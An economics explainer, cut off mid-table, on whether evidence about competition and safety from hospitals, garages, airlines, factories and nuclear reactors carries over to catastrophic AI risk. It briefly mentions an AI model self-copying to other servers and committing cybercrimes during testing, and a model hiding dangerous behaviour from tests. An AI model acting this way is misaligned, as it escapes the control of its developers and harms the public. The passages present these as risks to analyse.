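# Applying industry evidence on competition and safety to catastrophic AI risk

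## Why might safety evidence from other industries not apply to AI catastrophes?

Economists have long studied whether competition makes firms safer or more careless. A firm with many rivals might spend more on safety to win customers, or skimp on it to save money and time, and the evidence from older industries is mixed. The same question now applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, and governments can raise or lower that number, for instance through antitrust law. A market's concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of it.

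Both sides of the debate over concentrating AI development draw on older industries. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected competition to push AI firms to release models they privately knew were dangerous, and cited the car and chemical industries as precedents. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, drew the opposite lesson from aircraft. She argued in March 2024 that Boeing became "too big to fail" after buying its domestic competitors (Bloomberg Law, *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2024). She was speaking at an event that focused heavily on AI, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The think tank ITIF (2024) objected that Khan had ignored the economics of airliners, which have traditionally left room for only two viable producers worldwide.

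*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that concentration in the AI industry could improve or worsen safety. With less pressure from rivals, a dominant developer may "better internalize" the safety risks of its models, and the safety case for concentration depends heavily on its doing so. But it would also have monopoly profits to spend on building more powerful models faster, and a bigger stake in lobbying its regulators.

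### Who gets hurt and who pays

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Brake failure could injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. The owner chose the car and can refuse to buy another, but a pedestrian has no dealings with Volkswagen. The pedestrian is an outsider (or third party), meaning someone harmed by a firm's product or activity who is not its customer, employee, supplier or investor.

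The internalised share is the fraction of an accident's total cost that falls on the firm that caused it, through any kind of loss, such as lost sales, court damages, higher insurance premiums or damage to its own equipment. If an accident costs $100 million in total and the firm loses $30 million, the internalised share is 30%.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts accidents by who the victims are and by how large and frequent the losses are. Trout calls accidents that hurt customers "product accidents" and those that hurt outsiders "non-product accidents". The examples below are Trout's. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so also has a professional interest in insurance.

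| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool without certain safety features injures its buyer; a user comes to minor harm by following a model's faulty advice | A waste facility regularly leaks small amounts of toxins; a model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| **Large and rare (over $100 million)** | A plane crashes because of a manufacturing defect; an AI coding agent puts a bug into a client's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A nuclear reactor melts down; a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

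Trout's threshold for a large accident, $100 million, is low by the standards of the AI debate. A big developer could pay that much itself, but no developer could pay more than a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss, which is 100,000 times as large. The internalised share for accidents in the bottom right-hand box can therefore range from close to zero to close to 100%.

The table also leaves out deliberate misuse, because nobody can buy insurance against the consequences of their own attacks. This omission matters for AI because a criminal who uses a model to attack strangers is a customer who prefers models with weaker safeguards.

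### The argument, premise by premise

The case against borrowing evidence from other industries runs like this:

1. Most of the evidence on competition and safety concerns dangers to customers, who value their own safety.
2. Customers react to danger by paying less or going elsewhere, and this makes the firm bear part of the cost of its accidents.
3. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders, and private insurers could not cover the loss.
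4. Findings that depend on customers' reactions therefore do not carry over to AI catastrophes.

Everything here except the conclusion is a claim of fact that could turn out false.

Most of the evidence on competition and safety concerns harm to customers. Trout's review of the theory found a sizeable literature on product accidents, with models of how buyers learn about safety, how firms signal it and how reputation disciplines firms. For accidents that hurt outsiders, Trout calls the literature where competition, liability and environmental economics meet "thinly populated", and the empirical results too sparse for confident conclusions. A good set of studies on competition and factory emissions, for example, would weaken the premise that most evidence concerns customers, but only a handful exist and they disagree.

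There is even less evidence for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by a group of 96 experts chaired by Bengio, found a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It relied instead on theory and on other industries. Training a leading model is expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4), but answering one more query costs only a few cents, so the leader can capture a large market quickly. If a developer can take the lead by shortening its testing, it has a strong incentive to do so. The report cited the early commercial airlines as a precedent, because some of them skimped on safety procedures to keep fares competitive when margins were thin.

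The airline precedent is weaker support than it looks because the people at risk were passengers. If airlines skimped on safety anyway, customers' reactions can fail to prevent this even when customers' own lives are at stake, which is a reason to worry about AI. But the example is not evidence of how airlines treat people on the ground. The report also cites four works for its general claim that firms in such markets underinvest in safety. Two concern trade competition and standards for labour or pollution, and two concern digital platforms, so they are far from measuring what AI developers spend on safety. The report does acknowledge, against its claim, that a developer that releases risky models may lose its users' trust, which could matter more to it in the long run than the pressure to be quick.

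The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), listed market failures as one of four categories of difficulty in managing AI risk. It said that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, the price of a product used to make non-consensual intimate imagery doesn't reflect the harm to victims. It added that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and that it is uncertain how well existing liability law suits AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for what a model does. It found limited evidence that the common safety measures several leading developers have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term.

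By Trout's table, neither of the two editions' examples matches the case at issue, which is a large accident that hurts outsiders. Airline crashes are large accidents but hurt customers, and fake intimate images hurt outsiders but only one at a time.

Theory written for AI is more varied. In work on races, Askell and colleagues draw on a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to describe how a developer that cuts safety to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same, whether or not any customer reacts. In work on the market for AI products, Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a single language model provider that supplies several competing downstream firms. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it is not fully paid for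 the benefits. This result favours competition, at least downstream, but the model does not include catastrophic risks.

In the textbook case, customers' reactions make firms pay the full expected cost of the harm their products do to buyers. Suppose buyers know that a product will do each of them $50 of harm on average. They will pay $50 less for it than for a harmless version, so the firm bears that cost even if nobody sues. This is why some economists think liability law adds little for product accidents.

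According to Askell and colleagues, the textbook case requires that the firm know how dangerous its product is and that buyers be able to find out, either before they buy or by watching what happens to other buyers. Buyers of AI systems can learn little before they buy, since even developers struggle to explain what their models do. Watching other buyers works for faults that recur and do limited damage, but it is useless against a failure that happens once and cannot be undone. So even when customers are at risk, developers probably bear less than the full cost.

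When a product harms outsiders, the harm does not lower the price its buyers will pay. For example, facial recognition software invades the privacy of passers-by, but a police force does not pay less for it as a result. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology, because a firm that faces no liability for misuse may find that safeguards cost more than they return. Customers, investors and employees may still punish a firm for harming strangers. Researchers can test how large this reputational penalty is by comparing share prices after accidents and scandals that harmed customers with share prices after those that harmed outsiders.

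**Would a catastrophe harm outsiders and cost more than insurance could cover?** Askell and colleagues thought that a major AI disaster could affect a large part of society with no connection to the developer or its customers. They also thought that the loss might be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and that future generations, who might suffer too, cannot penalise anyone. Insurers' experience with nuclear accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks is a test of the claim about insurance.

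The same authors give the best objection in a footnote, which is that a failure that harms much of the population will also harm the company or its customers, and to that extent is not an externality. This objection has grown stronger since 2019. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and a global catastrophe would almost certainly affect them.

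This weakens the premise less than it seems to. If a careless developer causes a global disaster, it will reach a subscriber even if she chose a careful developer, and her one purchase hardly changes the odds. She has good reason to want the careless firm stopped but almost no reason to pay extra for the careful firm's model. For this kind of accident, she is in the position of an outsider even though she is a customer. A developer's own decisions, however, do change the odds of its ruin. How much the prospect of ruin restrains firms is a separate empirical question, and the answer could weaken or strengthen the whole argument.

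Industry findings that depend on customers reacting to safety don't apply to AI catastrophes whose victims aren't customers, but other findings can. Trout's review contains an example of each. Where products are close substitutes, firms take business from one another by offering safer ones, and may even spend more on safety than is efficient. This happens only if customers notice the difference in safety. When the victims are outsiders, investing in safety wins business only if it happens to lower production costs. The second example is safety research, which costs roughly the same however much a firm sells. With more rivals, each firm sells less, earns a lower return on the research and so does less of it. This effect doesn't depend on customers' reactions, so it applies equally to accidents that hurt outsiders.

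On these two findings, the argument weakens the case for competition more than the case for concentration, but it weakens both. In several of the models Trout reviews, reputation is better at keeping firms careful when there are fewer of them, and that effect also depends on buyers who care whether firms are careful.

The conclusion would also fail if the safety that customers pay for prevented catastrophes. A driver buys good brakes to protect herself, but they protect pedestrians too. Whether reliability and resistance to hacking would likewise prevent AI catastrophes is a question about engineering as much as economics.

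The older evidence may also depend on how much of the cost of a failure companies bear. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear much of that cost. If so, a study of competition among drug companies might have reached a different result had the companies borne little of the cost, even if every patient behaved the same way.

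### How much the internalised share matters

Trout measures safety against the efficient level of care, where one more dollar of precaution brings society one dollar of benefit. A simple model shows how far a firm's care will fall below that level when the firm bears only part of the loss.

Let *s* be the firm's spending on safety and *L* the total loss if the accident happens. The chance of the accident falls as spending rises, according to p(s) = p₀ exp(−ks), where p₀ is the chance with no spending at all and *k* measures how quickly money reduces the risk. The firm bears a fraction *f* of the loss, its internalised share. It therefore chooses *s* to minimise

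s + p(s)fL.

One more dollar of safety costs the firm a dollar and reduces its expected loss by k·p(s)·fL dollars. The firm keeps spending until these are equal, which leaves a remaining accident probability of

p(s) = 1/(kfL).

The remaining risk is inversely proportional to the internalised share, so halving the share doubles the risk. The firm reaches this level of risk by spending ln(k·p₀·fL)/k. If k·p₀·fL is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing, because even the first dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar or less.

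For illustration, we can use p₀ = 10%, L = $10 trillion and k = 1 per $1 billion, so that each extra $1 billion cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety, and estimates of p₀ and L vary enormously.

| Loss that the decision-maker bears | Internalised share | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (society as a whole) | 100% | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
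| $1 trillion | 10% | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | 1% | $2.3 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | nothing | 10% | $1 trillion |

A firm that stands to lose $100 billion spends a third as much on safety as society would want, and leaves a hundred times as much risk as society's preferred spending would. Someone who compared only the safety budgets would badly underestimate the difference in risk. The firm's choice is rational because spending another $1 billion would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.37%, which is worth $63 billion to society but only $0.63 billion to the firm.

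A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so *fL* stops growing once *L* exceeds that amount. A firm worth $100 billion that stands to lose everything will spend $2.3 billion whether the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

Competition enters the model in two ways. The first is racing, in which firms develop faster and less cautiously to beat a rival. Racing makes each unit of safety more expensive, because a firm can lose market share while it spends time on testing. If the price of safety doubles, the remaining risk doubles, which in this example is a small effect compared with the hundredfold increase from bearing only 1% of the loss. Competition may also change *f*, the share of the loss that the firm bears, by reducing the profits it would lose in a disaster or by giving its customers other suppliers to switch to. In that case, the two effects multiply.

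The model is crude. It covers only how carefully a firm develops AI, not how much AI it develops. It includes only one firm, so it leaves out the danger that rivals create for one another. It also assumes that the firm cares only about money. Askell and colleagues treat this as roughly a worst case and do not believe it of real AI companies. A developer whose founders or staff care about strangers will behave as if its share were higher.

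Serious estimates of what society should spend on AI risk are well above $6.9 billion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimates on the value people place on avoiding death, which is about $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of dying, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified without placing any value on future generations.

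*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure still. Even if the probability of catastrophe were about 1%, the very bottom of the range among AI experts, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk. No safety budget can eliminate it entirely, so this figure is better read as an upper limit on useful spending than as a target. The paper puts actual spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to 0% of GDP.

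The care model predicts a gap of that size for firms that internalise only a tiny share of the harm. The same gap would also appear if developers thought the danger was far smaller than these economists assume, or if they could find little useful safety work to pay for.

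## How does competition affect safety when customers are at risk, and when outsiders are?

If firms are careful because of how customers react, competition should improve safety where customers bear the danger and do little for it where outsiders do. Economists have studied both situations. The closest comparison is between English hospitals and New York garages, because the government fixed the price in both cases and sellers could win business only by offering something customers preferred.

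### Hospitals and exhaust tests

Before 2006, local health bodies in England negotiated prices and volumes with hospitals, and family doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital. The National Health Service then required doctors to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals, and it extended fixed prices to almost all hospital treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) used this reform to measure how competition affects death rates, comparing 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform gave isolated hospitals few new rivals, so their death rates show roughly what would have happened at the other hospitals without it.

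The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four hospitals with 25% each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single hospital gives 10,000. After the reform, a 10% lower index was associated with a 2.46% lower death rate among heart-attack patients. About 13% of these patients died in hospital within 28 days, so the difference was roughly a third of a percentage point. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and hospitals did not spend more. In the 2013 version, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

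The usual explanation is that when the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, hospitals gain from each extra patient but have to attract them with better care because they cannot cut prices. Patients did respond to quality, as hospitals with low heart-attack death rates before the reform gained more planned admissions afterwards than hospitals with high rates. Heart-attack patients arrive as emergencies and rarely choose their hospital, so they seem to have benefited from improvements that hospitals made to attract other patients.

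Before the reform, death rates were instead higher where hospitals had more neighbours. Patients were the ones at risk then too, but a public body chose their hospital, and it could bargain over price while having very little information about quality. Gaynor and colleagues point out that theory makes no general prediction when prices are free to move, and that studies of such markets disagree. Competition can evidently fail customers whose lives are at stake if whoever chooses for them knows the price but not the danger.

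New York requires car owners to have their exhaust tested, and state-licensed private garages do the testing. The owner wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the owner chooses. Mechanics can cheat by making temporary adjustments or testing a cleaner car instead. Estimates from California, Mexico and New York suggest that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. A garage can't charge extra for leniency, but it may keep the customer's repair business for years.

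Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional rival had a smaller effect than the one before, but pass rates kept rising up to the sixth. Several details make it hard to explain this by differences between the cars:

- Garages with more rivals were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.
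- Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.
- The effect was larger for cars whose tests were easier to rig. Cars built before 1996 have a tailpipe test that mechanics know how to manipulate, while newer ones report faults through an onboard computer.

New garages, which had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, were more lenient than established ones.

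In both markets, more competition gave customers more of what they wanted. This saved lives when the customers were patients who wanted to survive, but increased air pollution when they were drivers who wanted an emissions certificate.

Carmakers are a similar case. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions data from outside the laboratory to look for cheating across the industry. The researchers measured competition by each maker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found that fiercer competition led to more cheating.

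Some AI customers resemble the customer who wants a pass. A user may prefer a model that complies with more requests, including some it should refuse. A market in which developers could choose and pay their own safety evaluators would be an even closer parallel. The New York results suggest that adding evaluators to such a market would make evaluations more lenient.

### Airlines

Until 1978 the US government regulated air fares and routes. When it stopped, critics feared that competition would reduce profits and lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between profits and accidents with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The people at risk were mainly passengers and crew.

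Rose related each airline's accidents to its operating margin in the previous year (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue). When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was 7.4% lower, or about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and there was no clear effect among the largest.

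This evidence is about profit rather than competition, and it would count against competition only if competition lowered margins and nothing else made up for it. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of the research, reports that the accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after airline deregulation than in the ten years before. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s and kept falling at about the same pace after deregulation. Better aircraft and federal safety rules may have hidden some harm caused by competition, but that harm can't have been large.

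New airlines are a partial exception. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the figure for new airlines reflects only three fatal crashes, each at a different airline, and most studies that included non-fatal accidents found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. The evidence that new firms are careless is much stronger for garages than for airlines.

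A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. They were less safe when they were close to their profit target. Perhaps managers are most tempted to make small savings when these would determine whether they reach it.

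Some possible reasons for Rose's result have nothing to do with customers. An airline that has run out of cash and credit will put off buying newer aircraft whether a crash would kill its passengers or people on the ground. If lack of money explains the result, the result also applies when outsiders are at risk. An AI developer that lost money every year but had generous investors would not be short of cash, so its operating margin would be a poor guide to how careful it is.

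Airline passengers react weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 that happened with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, and the average loss in value was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance pays most of the direct costs, so this fall mostly reflects the lost business and higher premiums that investors expected later.

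Borenstein and Zimmerman called the airline's loss quite small relative to the total social cost of an accident. Suppose that a crash killed 100 people and that society would have paid $3 million to save each of them. The airline's $12 million loss, not counting the insurance premiums it had already paid, would be 4% of the $300 million social loss. If airlines bear so little of the cost of accidents that kill their own customers, we should expect less from customer pressure for safety in other industries.

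Before deregulation, the estimated loss of passengers after a crash was almost zero. In 13 accidents after deregulation, the airline lost an estimated 10% to 15% of one month's normal traffic over the next four months, although this figure is very imprecise. The timing fits the idea that customers punish a firm more when its rivals are competing hard for them. But customers forget quickly, as Rose's survey shows with the 1989 crash of a DC-10 at Sioux City. About one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the first two weeks, but by the eighth week bookings were within 10% of their old level.

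Fatal accidents are so rare that one more can greatly change an airline's record, which makes any estimate of their causes imprecise. The number of competitors a firm faces also isn't random, so places and industries with many firms may be safer or more dangerous for reasons other than competition.

### Competition among firms that build on AI models

Tsoy models an AI market in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. This makes it possible to separate the effect of competition from the effect of who is harmed. Tsoy's example is competing travel agencies that use AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can make such errors rarer by paying for more safety training data.

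Leaving aside the provider's own safety work for now, each agency chooses an amount of data *n* to minimise

A·b/n^β + λn.

In this expression, *b* is what accidents add to the agency's cost per sale if it buys no more than the minimum of data, β measures how quickly data makes accidents rarer, and λ is the price of a unit of data. *A* is the profit that the agency loses for each extra dollar of cost per sale. The agency does best by choosing

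n = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition affects safety through *A* in two ways. When a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, the agency sells more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. Sales taken from rivals benefit the agency but not the industry as a whole, so competing firms buy more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Competition also makes each firm smaller, and a smaller agency buys less data because it has fewer sales on which to save money.

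The table below shows both effects, calculated from Tsoy's formulas for products that are moderately close substitutes (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and β = 1. Values are scaled so that the choice of an agency with one rival equals 100.

| Competing firms | Safety data each firm buys | Amount that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Tsoy finds that competition pushes safety spending above the industry's optimum, but this doesn't mean that more competition leads to more safety. In this example, each firm spends less on safety as rivals arrive. With ten firms, each buys twice as much safety data as would be best for the industry, but a third less than it would with a single rival. The total safety work behind each product can recover when there are many firms, because the provider can charge each of them for work that benefits them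 all. With enough firms, the provider does so much that they stop adding any safety work of their own.

Who is harmed matters because *b* includes only the accident costs that the firm bears. Suppose the chatbot harms strangers who can't sue, and no regulator, customer or journalist takes up their cause. Then *b* is zero, and the firm buys no safety data no matter how many rivals it has. In this model, competition can strengthen or weaken an existing incentive but cannot create one. Fines for accidents, by contrast, raise *b* directly.

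In the model, a frontier developer corresponds to the provider, not to a travel agency. The provider bears no accident costs, so it profits from safety only because the agencies will accept higher fees for a safer model. It pays for all of its safety data but receives only part of the benefit, because it has to bargain over those fees. If it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gain in the bargaining, and has to quadruple its data to double the benefit, it buys a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit (as long as the agencies are still adding some of their own). All the agencies would be better off if they could jointly pay the provider to do more, but because each bargains separately, none has a reason to offer.

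The debate over concentration in AI is mostly about the number of providers, but Tsoy's main results assume only one. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that having several would make little difference. A second provider lowers the fees by giving the agencies a better alternative, but it doesn't change what anyone gains from a little more safety. This argument assumes that switching providers is costly, since otherwise the providers would undercut one another until none made a profit.

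These results concern fairly minor errors, not catastrophes, and these errors become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. The model also has no racing, because no provider can gain by releasing its product before another. It therefore helps show how competition and the internalised share interact, but it offers little guidance on whether several frontier developers would be more careful than one.

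### Factories and nuclear reactors

A factory's neighbours breathe its fumes, but its customers may live on another continent and not know about the pollution. Unlike the New York driver who wants a pass, these customers have no reason to want the harm, though they have no reason to avoid it either. Most of an AI developer's customers are probably in a similar position, since one subscription hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe.

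*The Effect of Competition on Toxic Pollution Releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) compares factories' releases of toxic chemicals with the degree of competition in their industries. It uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database to which factories must report these releases. The paper found that releases from individual factories fell as competition increased, which is evidence against the theory that competition harms outsiders.

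However, lower releases are weaker evidence that competition makes firms careful. A factory that loses orders to its rivals makes less and so releases less pollution, even if its methods are as dirty as before. If rivals then make the missing goods, the pollution has moved elsewhere. To measure care, researchers would need releases per tonne of product, and to measure total harm, they would need to add up releases across the whole industry.

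Nuclear power is an industry in which an accident could be catastrophic. When many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that earned their revenue by selling power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the safety records of reactors that were sold with those of reactors that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved.

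The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so a lost week of production mattered less. After the sale, the owner lost revenue as soon as a fault forced a shutdown. The owner therefore bore part of the cost of poor safety and had reason to prevent such faults, even though its customers could not tell which reactor their electricity came from.

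There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI. First, the companies that bought reactors often ran several already, so ownership became more concentrated as the electricity market became more competitive, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes. Second, the safety measures cover events such as fires and unplanned shutdowns, which happen often enough to count and are expensive for the owner. No American reactor melted down in the period. Preventing small faults presumably makes a meltdown less likely, but an owner could prevent many of the faults that interrupt production and still neglect a backup system that is needed once in 10,000 years.

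An AI developer also has reason to avoid some failures that its customers would never hear about, such as a training run that crashes after using weeks of computing time. Whether precautions against these failures would also prevent a catastrophe depends on how much the causes of the two overlap. For example, a model that hid its dangerous behaviour during testing would not interrupt the developer's work, so precautions against interruptions might not catch it.

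### Does the effect depend on who is harmed?

The table arranges the evidence by victim and adds what the person choosing the seller was trying to get.

| Setting | Who bore the harm | What the chooser wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, fixed prices | Customers | Good care | Fewer deaths with more competition (Gaynor and colleagues) |
| English hospitals, negotiated prices | Customers | Affordable care of uncertain quality | More deaths with more competition (Gaynor and colleagues) |
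| US airlines | Mainly customers | A safe, cheap flight, with safety hard to judge | Accidents kept falling after deregulation (Rose) |
| New York exhaust tests | Outsiders | A pass | More leniency with more competition (Bennett and colleagues) |
| US factories | Outsiders | Goods, regardless of fumes | Lower releases per factory with more competition (Simon and Prince) |
| US nuclear reactors | Mainly outsiders | Electricity, regardless of source | Safety no worse after deregulation, and better on some measures (Hausman) |

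Whether customers or outsiders are at risk does not predict very well how competition affects safety. Competition was associated with more deaths in one of the settings where customers were at risk, and with no harm or some improvement in two of the three settings where outsiders were. What the person choosing between competitors wants is a better predictor. Competition clearly improved safety where that person wanted safety and could see how safe each option was, and clearly damaged it where they wanted the unsafe option. Where they were indifferent or ill-informed, the outcome seems to have depended on other things, such as whether a fault interrupts production.

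This pattern comes from half a dozen cases, chosen partly because economists had data on them, so it is only weak evidence. It also has exceptions, such as diesel cars. Buyers mostly cared about price and performance, so by this pattern less competition should have made the cars cleaner. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Each company apparently feared that another would do more than the minimum. Their agreement removed that competition, to the detriment of people who breathe city air.

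For catastrophic AI risk, the pattern is less gloomy than the argument that customers have no reason to react. When customers are indifferent to a risk, developers have one less reason to be careful, but that alone doesn't make competition dangerous. Competition is more worrying when customers want something that raises the risk, such as weaker safeguards or greater capability, which may be much more important. If every improvement that customers want also makes a model more dangerous, developers competing for those customers will be in the same position as the New York garages.

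Firms in these industries did not have much to gain from being first. A garage does not capture the market by finishing its test a month before a rival, and an airline that postpones maintenance saves money but does not gain a permanent lead. The studies compare markets with more and fewer firms selling much the same service year after year. They therefore don't cover racing, which is the main reason people give for expecting competition between AI developers to be dangerous. A finding that competition did not harm reactor safety is somewhat reassuring about cost-cutting, but it gives almost no reassurance that AI developers won't rush.

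### Buchanan's argument about output

The total harm an industry does is the harm per unit multiplied by the number of units. The studies of hospitals, garages and reactors are about harm per unit, while *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (Buchanan, 1969) is about the number of units. A monopolist keeps its price high by producing less than competing firms would. If every unit harms outsiders, the monopolist therefore does less total harm, even if it doesn't care about them.

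An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make and does $30 of harm to outsiders. Competing firms sell at cost, so they sell 80 units at $20. A monopolist maximizes profit by selling 40 units at $60.

| | Units sold | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | $2,400 | $800 |
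| Monopoly | 40 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Monopoly with a tax of $30 per unit | 25 | $750 | $938 |
| Best possible output | 50 | $1,500 | $1,250 |

Net benefit is what the goods are worth to buyers, minus the cost of production and the harm. Monopoly produces a higher net benefit than competition here, and would for any harm above $20 per unit. Below that, customers lose more from the high price than outsiders gain. Buchanan was mainly arguing against the tax that economists usually recommend for a harmful product, which equals the amount of harm it does. A monopolist has already cut its output, and the tax makes it cut too far.

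Tsoy finds a related effect in AI products. A safer model lowers firms' costs, so they sell more and cause more of the harm that safety training can't remove. Counting the harm to consumers can therefore lower the best amount of safety spending, but only when most of the harm is the kind training can't prevent.

Buchanan's argument fits everyday harm from AI reasonably well. If a fixed fraction of requests produces scam messages or fake intimate images, a monopolist that charges more and answers fewer requests will produce fewer of both. But this holds only if the monopolist restricts its sales. A company that offers a free version to casual users and an expensive one to businesses can earn monopoly profits while turning hardly anyone away.

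The number of users still matters for deliberate catastrophic misuse, because each additional user might be an attacker. But a higher price drives away the people who value the product least, and someone planning to attack a power grid is likely to value a capable model highly enough to pay. Raising the price enough to halve the number of users would therefore probably remove far less than half of the danger.

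The argument fails for a catastrophe that comes from developing a model. In Trout's example, the model that escapes during testing causes harm before the developer has sold anything. A monopolist that plans to sell half as much still develops the same model. Its extra profits can also pay for a larger successor, as Vipra and Korinek warned, so it could restrict sales while developing more dangerous models.

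A version of Buchanan's argument might hold if risk depended on the number of separate development projects. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9%. With a single developer running one equally careful project, it would be 1%. But Buchanan's reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monopolist would run only one project. A monopolist sells less because extra sales push down its price, whereas a second training project may be years away from selling anything and could help keep new rivals out. The five developers' risks would probably not be independent either. Developers that use similar methods are likely to make the same mistakes, and the more their mistakes coincide, the less the risk falls when four of the five close.

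## Do firms lose business when they harm people who are not their customers?

In Buchanan's argument, demand is fixed, so customers buy from a harmful firm as readily as from a harmless one. If customers went elsewhere whenever a firm hurt strangers, the firm would have a reason to be careful even without a law. Economists have estimated how much firms lose this way.

### Why sellers keep their promises

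Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would deliver the quality it promised if no court could force it to. In their model, buyers can't judge the product before they pay, but they talk to one another, so a seller that cheats one of them loses them all. The threat of losing buyers doesn't keep a seller honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the seller would make no profit on future sales anyway. Buyers therefore have to pay more than cost, and Klein and Leffler likened the extra payment to protection money. The seller stays honest as long as the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

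Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. Let *c* be the cost of making a good product, *c₀* the cost of the worst product the seller could pass off as good, and *r* the interest rate over the time between purchases. The price must be at least

p = c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose a good appliance costs $100 to make, a shoddy one costs $60, each customer buys one a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The premium is 5% of $40, or $2. A seller that cheats charges $102 for something that cost $60, and makes $42 once. An honest seller makes $2 now and $2 every year after that, which is also worth $42 today. If the price were any lower, cheating would be more profitable.

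Buyers have to pay a larger premium if they are slow to notice bad quality. Shapiro mentions safety features as something that is hard to judge even after purchase. If buyers have only a probability *a* of noticing each year, *r* in the formula becomes *r/a*. For the appliance, this gives:

| Chance each year that buyers notice and leave | Premium needed on a $100 appliance |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 |
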